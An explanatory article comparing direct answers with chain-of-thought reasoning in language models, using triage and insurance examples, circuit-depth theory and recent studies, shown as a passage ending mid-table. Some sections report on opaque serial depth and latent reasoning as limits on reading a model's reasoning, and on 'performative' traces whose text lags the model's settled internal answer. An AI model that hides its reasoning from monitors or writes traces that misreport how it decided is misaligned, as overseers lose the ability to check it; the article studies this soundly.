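# Can AI models make good judgement calls without reasoning step by step?

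## What does it mean for a model to judge without reasoning?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Almost any question can be written as a text to continue, so organisations also use these models to make decisions, such as whether a message is a phishing attempt, how soon a patient needs a doctor, or whether an insurer should pay a claim. A model can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Written reasoning takes longer and costs more. It has made models far better at mathematics and logic, but it is much less clear whether it improves decisions that depend on judgement.

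### Judgement-heavy tasks

Some tasks have one derivation that anybody can check. If a shop sells 14 boxes of 12 pens and takes back 9 pens, it has sold 14 × 12 − 9 = 159 pens, and a mistake in either step is easy to see. Other tasks depend on a single cue. For example, the word "quarter-final" is usually enough to file a news story under sport.

A judgement-heavy task offers neither. It requires weighing several pieces of evidence against criteria that do not settle the answer mechanically. Competent people will disagree about some cases, but some verdicts are still clearly wrong, and events sometimes prove it.

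In an invented example, a 58-year-old man with diabetes walks into an emergency department complaining of indigestion and tiredness since the morning. He is sweating, his pulse is 104, his blood pressure is 108 over 70, and he rates his discomfort at 3 out of 10. A nurse, who has no formula for combining these facts, must place him on a five-level urgency scale, where level 1 means that he needs life-saving treatment at once and level 5 means that he can safely wait. He walked in and his pain is mild, which suggests level 3 or 4. But diabetes can mask the pain of a heart attack, and sweating with a fast pulse suggests level 2.

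Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a laptop ruined by coffee in a café. The policy covers the damage if it was sudden and accidental, if she reported it within 30 days, and if she took reasonable care of the laptop. She reported it on day 26, so the deadline is easy to check. The other two conditions are harder to judge because her open cup stood next to the keyboard and the repair shop found some older corrosion under the keys. An assessor has to decide how much each fact matters, and then approve or deny the claim.

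### How a model produces a verdict

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the input through all of the model's layers is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An output of T tokens therefore needs T forward passes (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). A one-token verdict needs one pass, and a 200-token explanation before it needs 200 more. Software can reuse work from earlier passes so that later ones take less computation, but the passes still have to happen one after another.

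Nobody needs to wait for the model to write its verdict, because the probabilities after a single pass already contain it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark on which they compared 30 models, read verdicts from openly available models in this way. They gave each option a short label: letters for a choice, digits for a level, "yes" or "no" for a condition. They ended the prompt exactly where the answer should start, ran one forward pass, and looked up the probability of each label. Then they divided each label's probability by the sum over all the labels:

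p(option k) = P(label k) / [P(label 1) + P(label 2) + … + P(label K)]

Suppose that for the laptop claim the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.54 and "deny" 0.18. The other 0.28 goes to tokens such as "The" or "Based", which would start a sentence. Dividing the first two probabilities by their sum, 0.72, gives 0.75 for approval and 0.25 for denial, so the verdict is to approve.

It is easy to read too much into that 0.75. The division leaves out the 0.28, much of which was the chance that the model would have started explaining itself. The figure also depends on how the question is asked. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of fast decision models, describes first-token probabilities as sensitive to the prompt. The figure is also not a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B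 gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, but its overall accuracy was 73.9%.

### Three arrangements

A direct answer is a verdict with no written reasoning before it. An evaluator can ask for one, but the model may ignore the request. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. An evaluator can also force a direct answer by writing the start of the model's reply and stopping the model after a few words.

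A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A user can prompt for one with a phrase like "think step by step", and some models have a thinking mode, a built-in setting that makes them write one before every answer. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a study of reasoning in text classification, describes the difference formally. A model that answers directly goes from the input x to the label y. With a chain of thought, it first generates a reasoning text z, one token at a time, and then chooses y given both x and z. A forward pass still produces the verdict, but its input now includes the model's written reasoning as well as the case.

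Trained-in judgement is a direct answer from a model that developers have trained to give the verdict that reasoning or expert labels would have given. It looks like any other direct answer; the difference is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A commercial example is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a model that takes in a case with a set of questions and returns a probability for each possible answer. It cannot write text. *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) notes that Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, an interface that software can call, both accept yes/no questions, choices and scores. But the Decisions API runs on GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, so it is closer to a plain direct answer.

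For the two invented cases, we assume that an experienced nurse would put the patient at level 2 and an experienced assessor would approve the claim.

| Arrangement | Patient | Laptop claim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "3" | "approve" |
| Chain of thought | About 150 tokens noting that diabetes can hide heart pain and that a fast pulse with sweating fits a heart attack, then "2" | About 150 tokens noting that the spill was sudden and the report in time, but that an open cup beside the keyboard was careless, then "deny" |
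| Trained-in judgement | "2" | "approve" |

Reasoning step by step corrects the judgement about the patient but leads to the wrong one about the claim. Writing things out can draw attention to a fact that a quick reading underweights, but it can also exaggerate a minor one, such as the coffee beside the laptop, which most people would call ordinary use in a café. The trained model gets both cases right, but only if its training included enough cases like these.

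Results from Chen and colleagues allow a comparison of the three on one underlying model. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, scored 70.2% across 87 tasks when they read its verdict directly, and 75.6% when they let it write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, which its developers made by training Qwen3.8-27B further to decide in one pass, scored 73.0%, so the training gained about half as much as reasoning did. The tasks range from spotting phishing to forecasting energy prices, and the proportion could be quite different for triage or claims. Further training can also lower scores. CLM-v0.1-8B, another one-pass model, scored 17.8 points below the general model it came from.

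The remaining gap may have little to do with size. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of 14 such decision models as judges of other models' answers, compared a small one with text-writing models of the same size. It attributes the small model's remaining deficit on questions of correctness to its lack of reasoning.

### Scoring the verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. The reasoning gain is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B had a reasoning gain of 5.4 points in the comparison above.

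Accuracy can be misleading when one outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 100 laptop claims fail the criteria and 80 meet them. A model that denies 16 of the bad claims and, by mistake, 8 of the good ones is right on 88 claims, so its accuracy is 88%. A program that approved every claim would be 80% accurate. Recall and the false positive rate give a clearer comparison. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that a classifier catches. If "positive" means a claim that deserves denial, the model's recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the program's is zero. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that a classifier wrongly flags, which for the model is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Even at that rate, a third of the model's denials (8 of 24) went to customers with valid claims.

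Urgency levels need something else, because confusing level 2 with level 3 is a smaller mistake than confusing it with level 5. Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, corrects it for chance and penalises larger disagreements more. A common version squares the distance between the two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

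A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Say a nurse rates ten patients 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Model A matches her on eight, but rates one level-2 patient and one level-4 patient as 3. Its average squared distance from her ratings is 0.2. Pairing the nurse's ratings with the model's at random would give an average of 1.88, so kappa is 1 − 0.2/1.88, or about 0.89. Model B also matches her on eight, but it rates a level-2 patient, who needs prompt care, as 5, the least urgent level, and a level-5 patient as 2. Its average squared distance is 1.8, against 2.08 by chance, so its kappa is only about 0.13, even though both models are 80% accurate.

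All of these measures need a known right answer. For judgement-heavy tasks, that answer usually comes from an expert, and experts sometimes disagree. If a model agrees with a nurse as often as a second nurse would, the labels may not be able to show any further improvement.

### The comparison with fast and slow thinking

Writers on AI have borrowed two terms from psychology. System 1 thinking is fast, automatic and effortless, as when a person recognises a face, and a model's direct answer resembles it. System 2 thinking is slow and deliberate, as in long division, and a chain of thought resembles it. Roitman traces the idea to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s; Stanovich and West later introduced the names, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous.

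A model that judges without reasoning only loosely resembles a person using System 1. Some psychologists doubt that people have two systems. Osman argued that the evidence fits a single system whose properties vary by degree, and Keren and Schul pointed out that speed, effort and awareness don't always go together in experiments, so a process can be quick and still deliberate. AI researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Roitman counts ordinary language models as System 2 because they write token by token, however short the answer, and keeps "System 1" for models that output a decision directly. For judgement, it only matters whether the model writes any reasoning before its verdict.

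Judging "without reasoning" can only mean judging without written reasoning, because a large model does a lot of computation before even an immediate answer. A model with 27 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads. If the patient's record is 500 tokens long, the model performs about 27 trillion operations before the first token of its reply. These are spread over many layers, each working on the output of the one before, and some of this computation may amount to weighing the evidence.

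### Cost, delay and reasons

Whether a reasoning model is worth its higher price depends heavily on volume. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons and was run at its lowest reasoning setting, reached 81.1% accuracy at $10.38 per 1,000 requests. Jev, the fast model, reached 72.6% at about five cents. An insurer with 50,000 laptop claims a year would pay about $519 for Opus and under $3 for Jev, and saving $516 would not justify losing 8.5 points of accuracy. A messaging service that screens 100 million messages a day would pay about $1.04 million a day for Opus and $5,200 for Jev.

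The importance of delay also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.3 seconds per request and Jev about a third of a second. That difference doesn't matter to a nurse who has several minutes with the patient, but it matters a lot in a phone conversation or at a payment terminal, and even more when a program makes hundreds of small decisions in a row. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) advertises decisions up to ten times faster than the same model gives through its usual interface. However, Ariel and colleagues point out that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

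A customer whose claim fails will also want to know why, and a nurse who doubts a level 3 will want to see how the model took the sweating into account. A chain of thought gives them a text they can read and dispute, while a direct answer gives them only a label and perhaps a probability. They can ask for an explanation afterwards, but it cannot have influenced an answer the model has already given. Reasons written before the answer are not automatically better evidence of how the model reached it. In Roitman's account, Wason and Evans found that people often made up justifications for choices that a quick, automatic process had already made.

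## What does written reasoning add to what a model can compute at once?

A model that writes out its reasoning computes for longer than when it answers directly, but it uses the same weights and so has no extra knowledge to draw on. The extra computation matters most where one step needs the result of another. How much it helps in setting a triage level or deciding a laptop claim therefore depends on how many such steps the judgement contains.

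### Layers and written tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. Each layer updates every hidden state in two steps and passes the results to the next layer. The first step, attention, mixes in a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the second transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

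A layer works on all the tokens at the same time, so a long patient record needs no more layers than a short one. But a step that depends on another step usually has to wait for a later layer, and a model has a fixed number of layers, typically a few dozen. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each hold a ball, and Anna's is red. Anna and Ben swap balls, then Ben and Carla, then Anna and Carla. The red ball goes to Ben, then to Carla, then back to Anna. A model that answers at once has to work this out from one layer to the next. It could use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs and then combining the pairs, but a long enough list would still need more layers than the model has.

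Writing lets a model get round this limit. Within a single forward pass, results move only up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Once the model has written "Ben has the red ball", that sentence is part of its input, and the next forward pass can use it from the first layer on. Each token carries little information back, because only the chosen word is passed on, without the numbers used to choose it.

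### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about this limit in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They treated a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates that carries signals from the inputs to an output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. Their results concern two families of circuits whose depth stays the same as the input gets longer and whose size grows only moderately. AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. The larger family, TC0, also has majority gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are on.

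Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that if the model also stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, it can solve only problems in AC0, which is a tighter limit. With T written steps, the same transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of about T gates can solve. For example, following swaps among five objects is outside AC0, but a transformer can do it with a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the list of swaps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays within AC0, so it cannot solve this problem.

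They also trained small transformers on four problems. Modular addition splits into parallel parts, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. On the other three problems, models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed, while models with a chain of thought needed only a few.

The stronger form of the theory rests on a conjecture. If a model's numbers can grow more precise as the input gets longer, the limit is TC0 instead of AC0, and when Li, Liu and colleagues wrote, it was believed but not proven that following swaps lies outside TC0. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, a paper from June 2026, still describes strong limits on TC0 circuits as a central open problem. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without end while the number of layers stays fixed, so they do not settle whether a model with several dozen layers can follow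 five swaps or weigh a dozen facts about a patient.

Tests of real models show that the limit can matter on quite small problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) asked two openly available models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple-choice questions about swaps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

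| Objects | Guessing | Llama, direct | Llama, chain of thought | Qwen, direct | Qwen, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 58 | 19 | 84 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |

The direct answers were no better than guesses even with three objects, a problem that surely fits into these models' layers. So a model can have enough layers for a computation and still not have learned to do it without writing out the steps.

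### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much a model can do in one pass, because some layers do more than others. In the Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a more exact measure, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. Each operation may combine at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n.

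For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculated a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the input. A patient record of 512 tokens gives 11,502, and the longest input the model accepts, 131,072 tokens, gives 11,662. A record 256 times as long adds only 160 steps. These figures are upper bounds, since a shorter circuit might compute the same function, and nobody has a practical way to find the shortest one.

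If the model writes 150 tokens before its verdict, it can chain 150 more passes, for up to about 1.7 million dependent operations in total. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the depth of a single pass has grown slowly in open models in recent years. According to Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, no open model that reasons in words exceeds 17,000 by their measure. Developers have made computations longer by having models write more.

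Some new designs could work through a long chain of dependent steps and then give a verdict without written reasoning. A latent reasoning model feeds hidden states back into its first layer without turning them into words, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of silent passes. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes anything. For either model, comparing direct answers with reasoned ones would then be much weaker evidence of whether a task needs such steps.

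### Does weighing several cues need a long chain?

Take the diabetic patient with indigestion from the first section, and suppose we give each cue points for urgency level 2 over level 3:

| Cue | Points if read alone | Points given his diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating | +2 | +2 |
| Fast pulse | +1 | +1 |
| Walked in | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mild pain | −2 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 (level 3) | +1 (level 2) |

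Mild pain is less reassuring in a patient with diabetes, so it should count for less. This takes about four dependent steps: recognising the cues (a pulse of 104 is fast for an adult at rest), adjusting the weight of the pain, adding up the weights, and comparing the total with zero. Going from four cues to eight adds one more level of pairwise addition. This kind of weighted vote is in TC0 for any number of cues. The tighter AC0 limit rules out exact votes over an unlimited number of inputs, but a nurse weighs perhaps ten facts, and a model can add ten numbers with four levels of addition.

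On this argument, a forward pass with thousands of dependent operations is ample for most weighing of evidence. As the swap questions show, that is not enough to recommend direct answers, because the model must also have learned the right weights and the exception for diabetes, and its layers must apply them in a workable order. If the layer that links diabetes with painless heart attacks comes before the layer that recognises a possible heart problem, the recognition comes too late for the link to be used. Writing "this could be his heart" feeds the idea back in at the first layer, giving the model another chance to use what it has learned about diabetes. Written reasoning can therefore improve even a judgement that in principle needs few dependent steps.

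Many tasks that call for judgement also include steps that depend on earlier ones. If a child has swallowed tablets, the nurse has to multiply the number of tablets by their strength, divide by the child's weight and compare the result with a toxic dose. If an insurance deadline runs from the day the customer discovered the damage, the assessor may first have to work out that date from two letters. Writing out the steps should help with these parts, though ordinary software could also do the arithmetic. It helps less with judging whether leaving an open cup beside a keyboard was careless.

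### How much mathematics fits into one pass

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how much mathematics models can do without written reasoning. The method comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. An evaluator records how long a person needs for each task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

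Greenblatt tested models on easy mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning it solved about half the problems that take a person that long. The horizon had been doubling about every nine months, and extrapolating that rate gives nearly nine minutes a year later. In an earlier test, Greenblatt found that models did substantially better if the prompt repeated the problem. Repetition adds no layers, so it presumably helped by giving the model more tokens to compute over in parallel.

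The human times are the weak point because Greenblatt did not measure them. Opus 4.5, with thinking switched on, estimated how long each problem would take the median participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians. Greenblatt considered the estimates roughly reasonable but wrote that real human times would be better. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but it would still double every nine months. If the errors were larger for harder problems, both the horizon and the doubling time would change.

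The estimate does not measure judgement, so it does not show that a model can handle every triage decision that takes a nurse under 3.5 minutes. The time a person needs is a poor guide to how much serial work a judgement contains. In a mathematics problem, most of a person's time goes on steps that depend on each other. A nurse spends much of the time asking questions and taking a pulse, and an assessor may spend an hour reading a 40-page claim file whose facts a model could take in at once. The 50% success rate would also be hard to define for triage, because a nurse's decision has no answer that everybody accepts.

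### Splitting one large choice into small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the benefit of reasoning without appealing to depth. They treat answering a question as choosing among N possible answers. By their derivation, the error of a direct answer grows as

error ∝ N^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of dimensions along which inputs really vary. More answers hurt in two ways. Each answer gets fewer training examples, so a new case lies further from the nearest familiar one. The answers also lie closer together, so the model has to draw finer distinctions. Each effect contributes a factor of N^(1/d).

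A chain of thought replaces the single choice with a series of smaller ones. If the steps offer m₁, m₂, … options, the chain can reach m₁ × m₂ × … answers, while its error is at most proportional to the sum m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …. For d = 4 and 10,000 possible answers, the error bound for a direct choice is √10,000 = 100, up to a constant factor. Four steps with ten options each reduce it to 4 × √10, or about 12.6. Splitting the choice too finely raises the bound again. Yes/no steps would need 14 steps to distinguish 10,000 answers, which gives 14 × √2, or about 20. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), or about seven for d = 4.

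Some results from real models fit this account. When Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary how long Qwen2.5-7B reasoned about math problems, its error was lowest at an intermediate length. They noted that such results do not prove an optimal length exists.

The account seems to rule out any benefit from reasoning before a verdict with two options. Approving or denying a claim is already the smallest possible choice, with a relative error of √2, or about 1.4, and adding one yes/no step before it doubles that figure. If the number of possible answers were what mattered, reasoning first could only add chances to go wrong.

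Six of Mehrafarin and Konstas's tasks have two possible answers, so we can use their results to test this. The table shows the gain from reasoning on each task, in percentage points.

| Task | What the model decides | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | Whether the last person in a chain of claims about who lies is truthful | 40 | 37 |
| Boolean Expressions | Whether a nested "and/or/not" expression is true | 26 | 23 |
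| Navigate | Whether a list of moves leads back to the start | 20 | 19 |
| StrategyQA | A yes/no question that combines several facts | 11 | 5 |
| Causal Judgement | Whether most people would say that one event in a story caused another | 6 | −1 |
| Sports Understanding | Whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible | 5 | 5 |

Every row has the same number of possible answers, yet the gain from written reasoning ranges from −1 to 40 points. The gain is large where each step depends on the last and small where the model has to weigh a situation or recognise something. Causal Judgement is the task closest to the laptop claim, but its small gain is weak evidence for trusting direct answers. It has only 187 questions, so a gain of 6 points is about 11 questions. Accuracy was between 53% and 59% with or without reasoning, so neither model did much better than chance.

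Nadgir and colleagues' own synthetic task helps to explain why the number of possible answers is misleading. A small transformer gives a yes/no answer about one branch of a tree of logical rules. Only two answers are possible, but the model first has to find the right branch among many, and reasoning through the tree step by step reduces its error. The N in their formula is better read as the number of different situations the model has to tell apart.

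Their experiment with photographs has a similar implication for loose criteria. They trained a model to sort pictures of 100 kinds of object into groups. When they merged related kinds, error fell as the number of groups fell, as the formula implies. When they merged kinds at random, error stayed about the same however few groups there were, because each group contained unrelated things. Verdicts can also group unrelated cases. "Deny" covers late claims, laptops that were already failing and careless customers, and level 2 in triage includes possible heart attacks and possible strokes. So choosing between two verdicts may be as hard as choosing among the many kinds of case they cover.

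It is uncertain how far the formula applies to such verdicts anyway, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer and that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible. The first assumption fails for a judgement on which two experienced assessors might differ.

### Turning a direct answer towards the right one

Mehrafarin and Konstas's main experiment, from November 2026, seems to show that a model can do without nearly all of its written reasoning. They changed a single hidden state for each question, just before the model began its direct answer. Averaged over 25 tasks, the results were:

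| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Direct answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

After the change, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question. With a chain of thought, Llama wrote 197 and Qwen 245.

For each question, the researchers ran the model with a chain of thought and saved the hidden state at every token it wrote, at one of the late layers. For each saved state, they then ran the question again with a prompt that asked only for the answer, and replaced that prompt's last hidden state with the saved one. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. About 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Finally, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and rotated the answer-only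 prompt's last hidden state to point in the resulting direction, without changing its length.

The researchers therefore needed the answer key to build the direction, because they used it to label the states. When there are only two possible verdicts, this comes close to giving the model the answer. Suppose a model writes 150 tokens about the laptop claim, and 70 of the saved states make the direct run answer "approve" while 80 make it answer "deny". If the correct answer in the key is "approve", the researchers build the direction from the 70 states, and the model will very probably approve. If it were "deny", the same procedure would push the model to deny.

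The results support this suspicion. On the two-way tasks, nearly half of Qwen's saved states counted as recovering, roughly what one would expect if each state simply leaned towards one of the two answers. On Causal Judgement, a simple classifier trained on other questions could barely distinguish Qwen's recovering states from its failed ones, yet the rotation raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. The direction therefore contributed something specific to each question, most likely the correct answer.

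Luck explains less in arithmetic, where a model is unlikely to hit the right number by chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 26% of Llama's saved states led to the correct number, so those states did contain the result of a calculation or much of the work towards it. But the model had done that calculation in its chain of thought. The rotated models also still wrote out steps when a problem needed them. On GSM8K, Llama averaged 39 tokens and Qwen 52, far more than a number alone takes. Qwen did worse with the rotation than with a chain of thought on six tasks, all among the seven where reasoning helped it most, including arithmetic and swaps among five or seven objects.

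The method cannot yet improve a direct answer to a new question. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and applied the average to each one. Accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than the ordinary direct answers. They also trained a simple predictor to estimate the direction from the prompt alone, and that didn't help either. The last few layers can turn a suitable hidden state into a correct answer, but nobody has found a way to produce that state without first generating the reasoning and checking it against the answer key. The researchers suggest training a model on the directions they collected, which would be another way of training reasoning into the weights.

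### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

A more practical way to save tokens would be to stop a chain of thought once further steps no longer improve the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for that point in nine open models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning and science. After each step of a chain, they converted the model's hidden states into token probabilities, as if the model had to answer there, and counted the model as settled if it gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the written text had reached that answer.

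The model's written reasoning matched the state of its internal answer at 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal answer had stopped changing but the model was still writing as if working the problem out. In a check of 314 chains with such steps, the settled answer never changed during any of these steps. Replacing their text with unrelated text changed final accuracy by 0.2 points, well within chance.

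The 58% is a share of the mismatches, not of all steps, so it doesn't show how much reasoning a model could skip. The measure somewhat favours early settling, because people and models usually state their answer last, even when every earlier step contributed to it. It also relies on the probability of the correct answer, which nobody knows when a real claim arrives.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of individual steps more directly. They inserted an error into one step of a chain, removed everything after it, and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the effect peaked 70–85% of the way through the chain, usually at the fifth step of six on school mathematics problems. Steps before the peak had a large effect in most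 cases, while later steps had little effect or a negative one. For Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, an error in a mathematics chain removed nearly all of the model's confidence margin.

Gemma 2 9B was an exception on a set of logic puzzles. It was 99% accurate, and errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer, so it evidently did not rely on its written reasoning. But Ye and colleagues tested only chains of reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, so their results cannot show how often a late step corrects a wrong one.

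These findings support trimming the end of a reasoning chain more than removing the whole chain. If a model settles on level 2 for the patient at the third of eight sentences, the last five may be superfluous, but the first three may be what moved it from level 3. Li, Yang and colleagues found that reasoning tended to improve accuracy most in the settings where the text and the internal answer were least synchronized. Settling early therefore does not mean that a direct answer would have been as good. That would require the model to reach its final verdict before it writes the first word, which can be tested by comparing its direct and reasoned answers on the same cases.

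## How can a direct answer be compared fairly with a reasoned one?

A fair comparison needs direct answers given without reasoning, but models often reason even when the prompt asks for the verdict alone. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons that included a direct answer, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning first. In those studies, the researchers had asked for the final answer only, shown examples with bare answers, or simply posed the question. A model that reasons before its "direct" answer already gets part of the benefit, so the measured gain from reasoning comes out too small.

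### Requested and forced answers

Ariel and colleagues gave every model every question in three conditions. For a chain of thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step". For a requested direct answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced direct answer, the researchers also began the model's reply with the opening of a box for the answer, and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

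In one question, a boy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by instead. With a chain of thought, a Qwen model with 30 billion weights wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, the model explained the rule about reciprocals anyway and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When the researchers forced it to answer immediately, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. Comparing only the first two replies would suggest that reasoning made no difference, but both replies included reasoning.

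The main panel had 29 openly available models with up to 35 billion weights, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers repeated the experiment on six larger models, with up to 675 billion weights, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its thinking mode off. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (puzzles of logic and language, including the swap and lying tasks from the previous section). The researchers held back a fourth set, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and used it to test their findings after finishing the other analyses.

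Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change accuracy, so the researchers ran each condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged each model's gain over them, which made the gains very stable. Any two templates gave the same order of gain for 92–96% of pairs of models, as long as the researchers obtained the direct answers in the same way.

### How much the choice matters

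Ariel and colleagues called a requested answer long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and used w for a model's share of long answers. On average, w was 43% on both mathematics sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others. Some long answers only restate the question. A judge model read a sample of 2,525 replies and found a step towards the answer, such as a calculation, in 44% of the long ones on BIG-Bench Hard and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

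The wording of the request had a large effect on how many answers were long. With no instruction about working, every GSM8K answer was long. Even when the request forbade any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers were still long, as mentioned in the first section. But forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings the researchers tried.

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics sets, and it also reasoned when asked not to. On 398 competition problems, reasoning raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with asking it for a direct answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to give one. Someone deciding whether to pay for reasoning could reach opposite conclusions depending on which comparison they used, although the model, the questions and the chains of thought are the same.

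The choice also changes which models seem to benefit most. For every pair of models, the researchers checked which one gained more, first against requested answers and then against forced ones. The order reversed for about a fifth of the pairs on each of the three main benchmarks, from 18% on BIG-Bench Hard to 21% on MATH-500. Many of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs that differed by more than 5 points under both methods still reversed.

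Some published conclusions also depend on whether direct answers are requested or forced. Researchers have reported that larger models gain more from a chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues checked this on MATH-500 in eight series of models that differ only in size. It held in seven series when the chain of thought was compared with requested answers, and in four when it was compared with forced ones. Showing a model five solved examples first lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.67 points with requested answers and raised it by 2.87 with forced ones. The examples contained only answers, and models that copied this style no longer reasoned without being asked.

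### Correcting for spontaneous reasoning

If a model's long requested answers are as accurate as its chains of thought, and its short ones as accurate as forced answers, then its requested accuracy R is a mixture of the two:

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

where C is accuracy with a chain of thought and F is accuracy with forced answers. Subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

The gain from reasoning over requested direct answers should equal the gain over forced direct answers multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the share of problems that the model answers at length despite the request. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the competition problems, so the predicted gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or about 3.4. The measured gain was 2.7, so spontaneous reasoning explains most of the gap between 16.0 and 2.7.

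The table shows the model's results on a smaller sample of 100 questions per benchmark. Accuracies and w are in per cent and gains are in points. For HotpotQA, w counts answers longer than 64 tokens.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Requested | Forced | w | Gain against requested | Gain against forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
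| MATH-500 | 98.9 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
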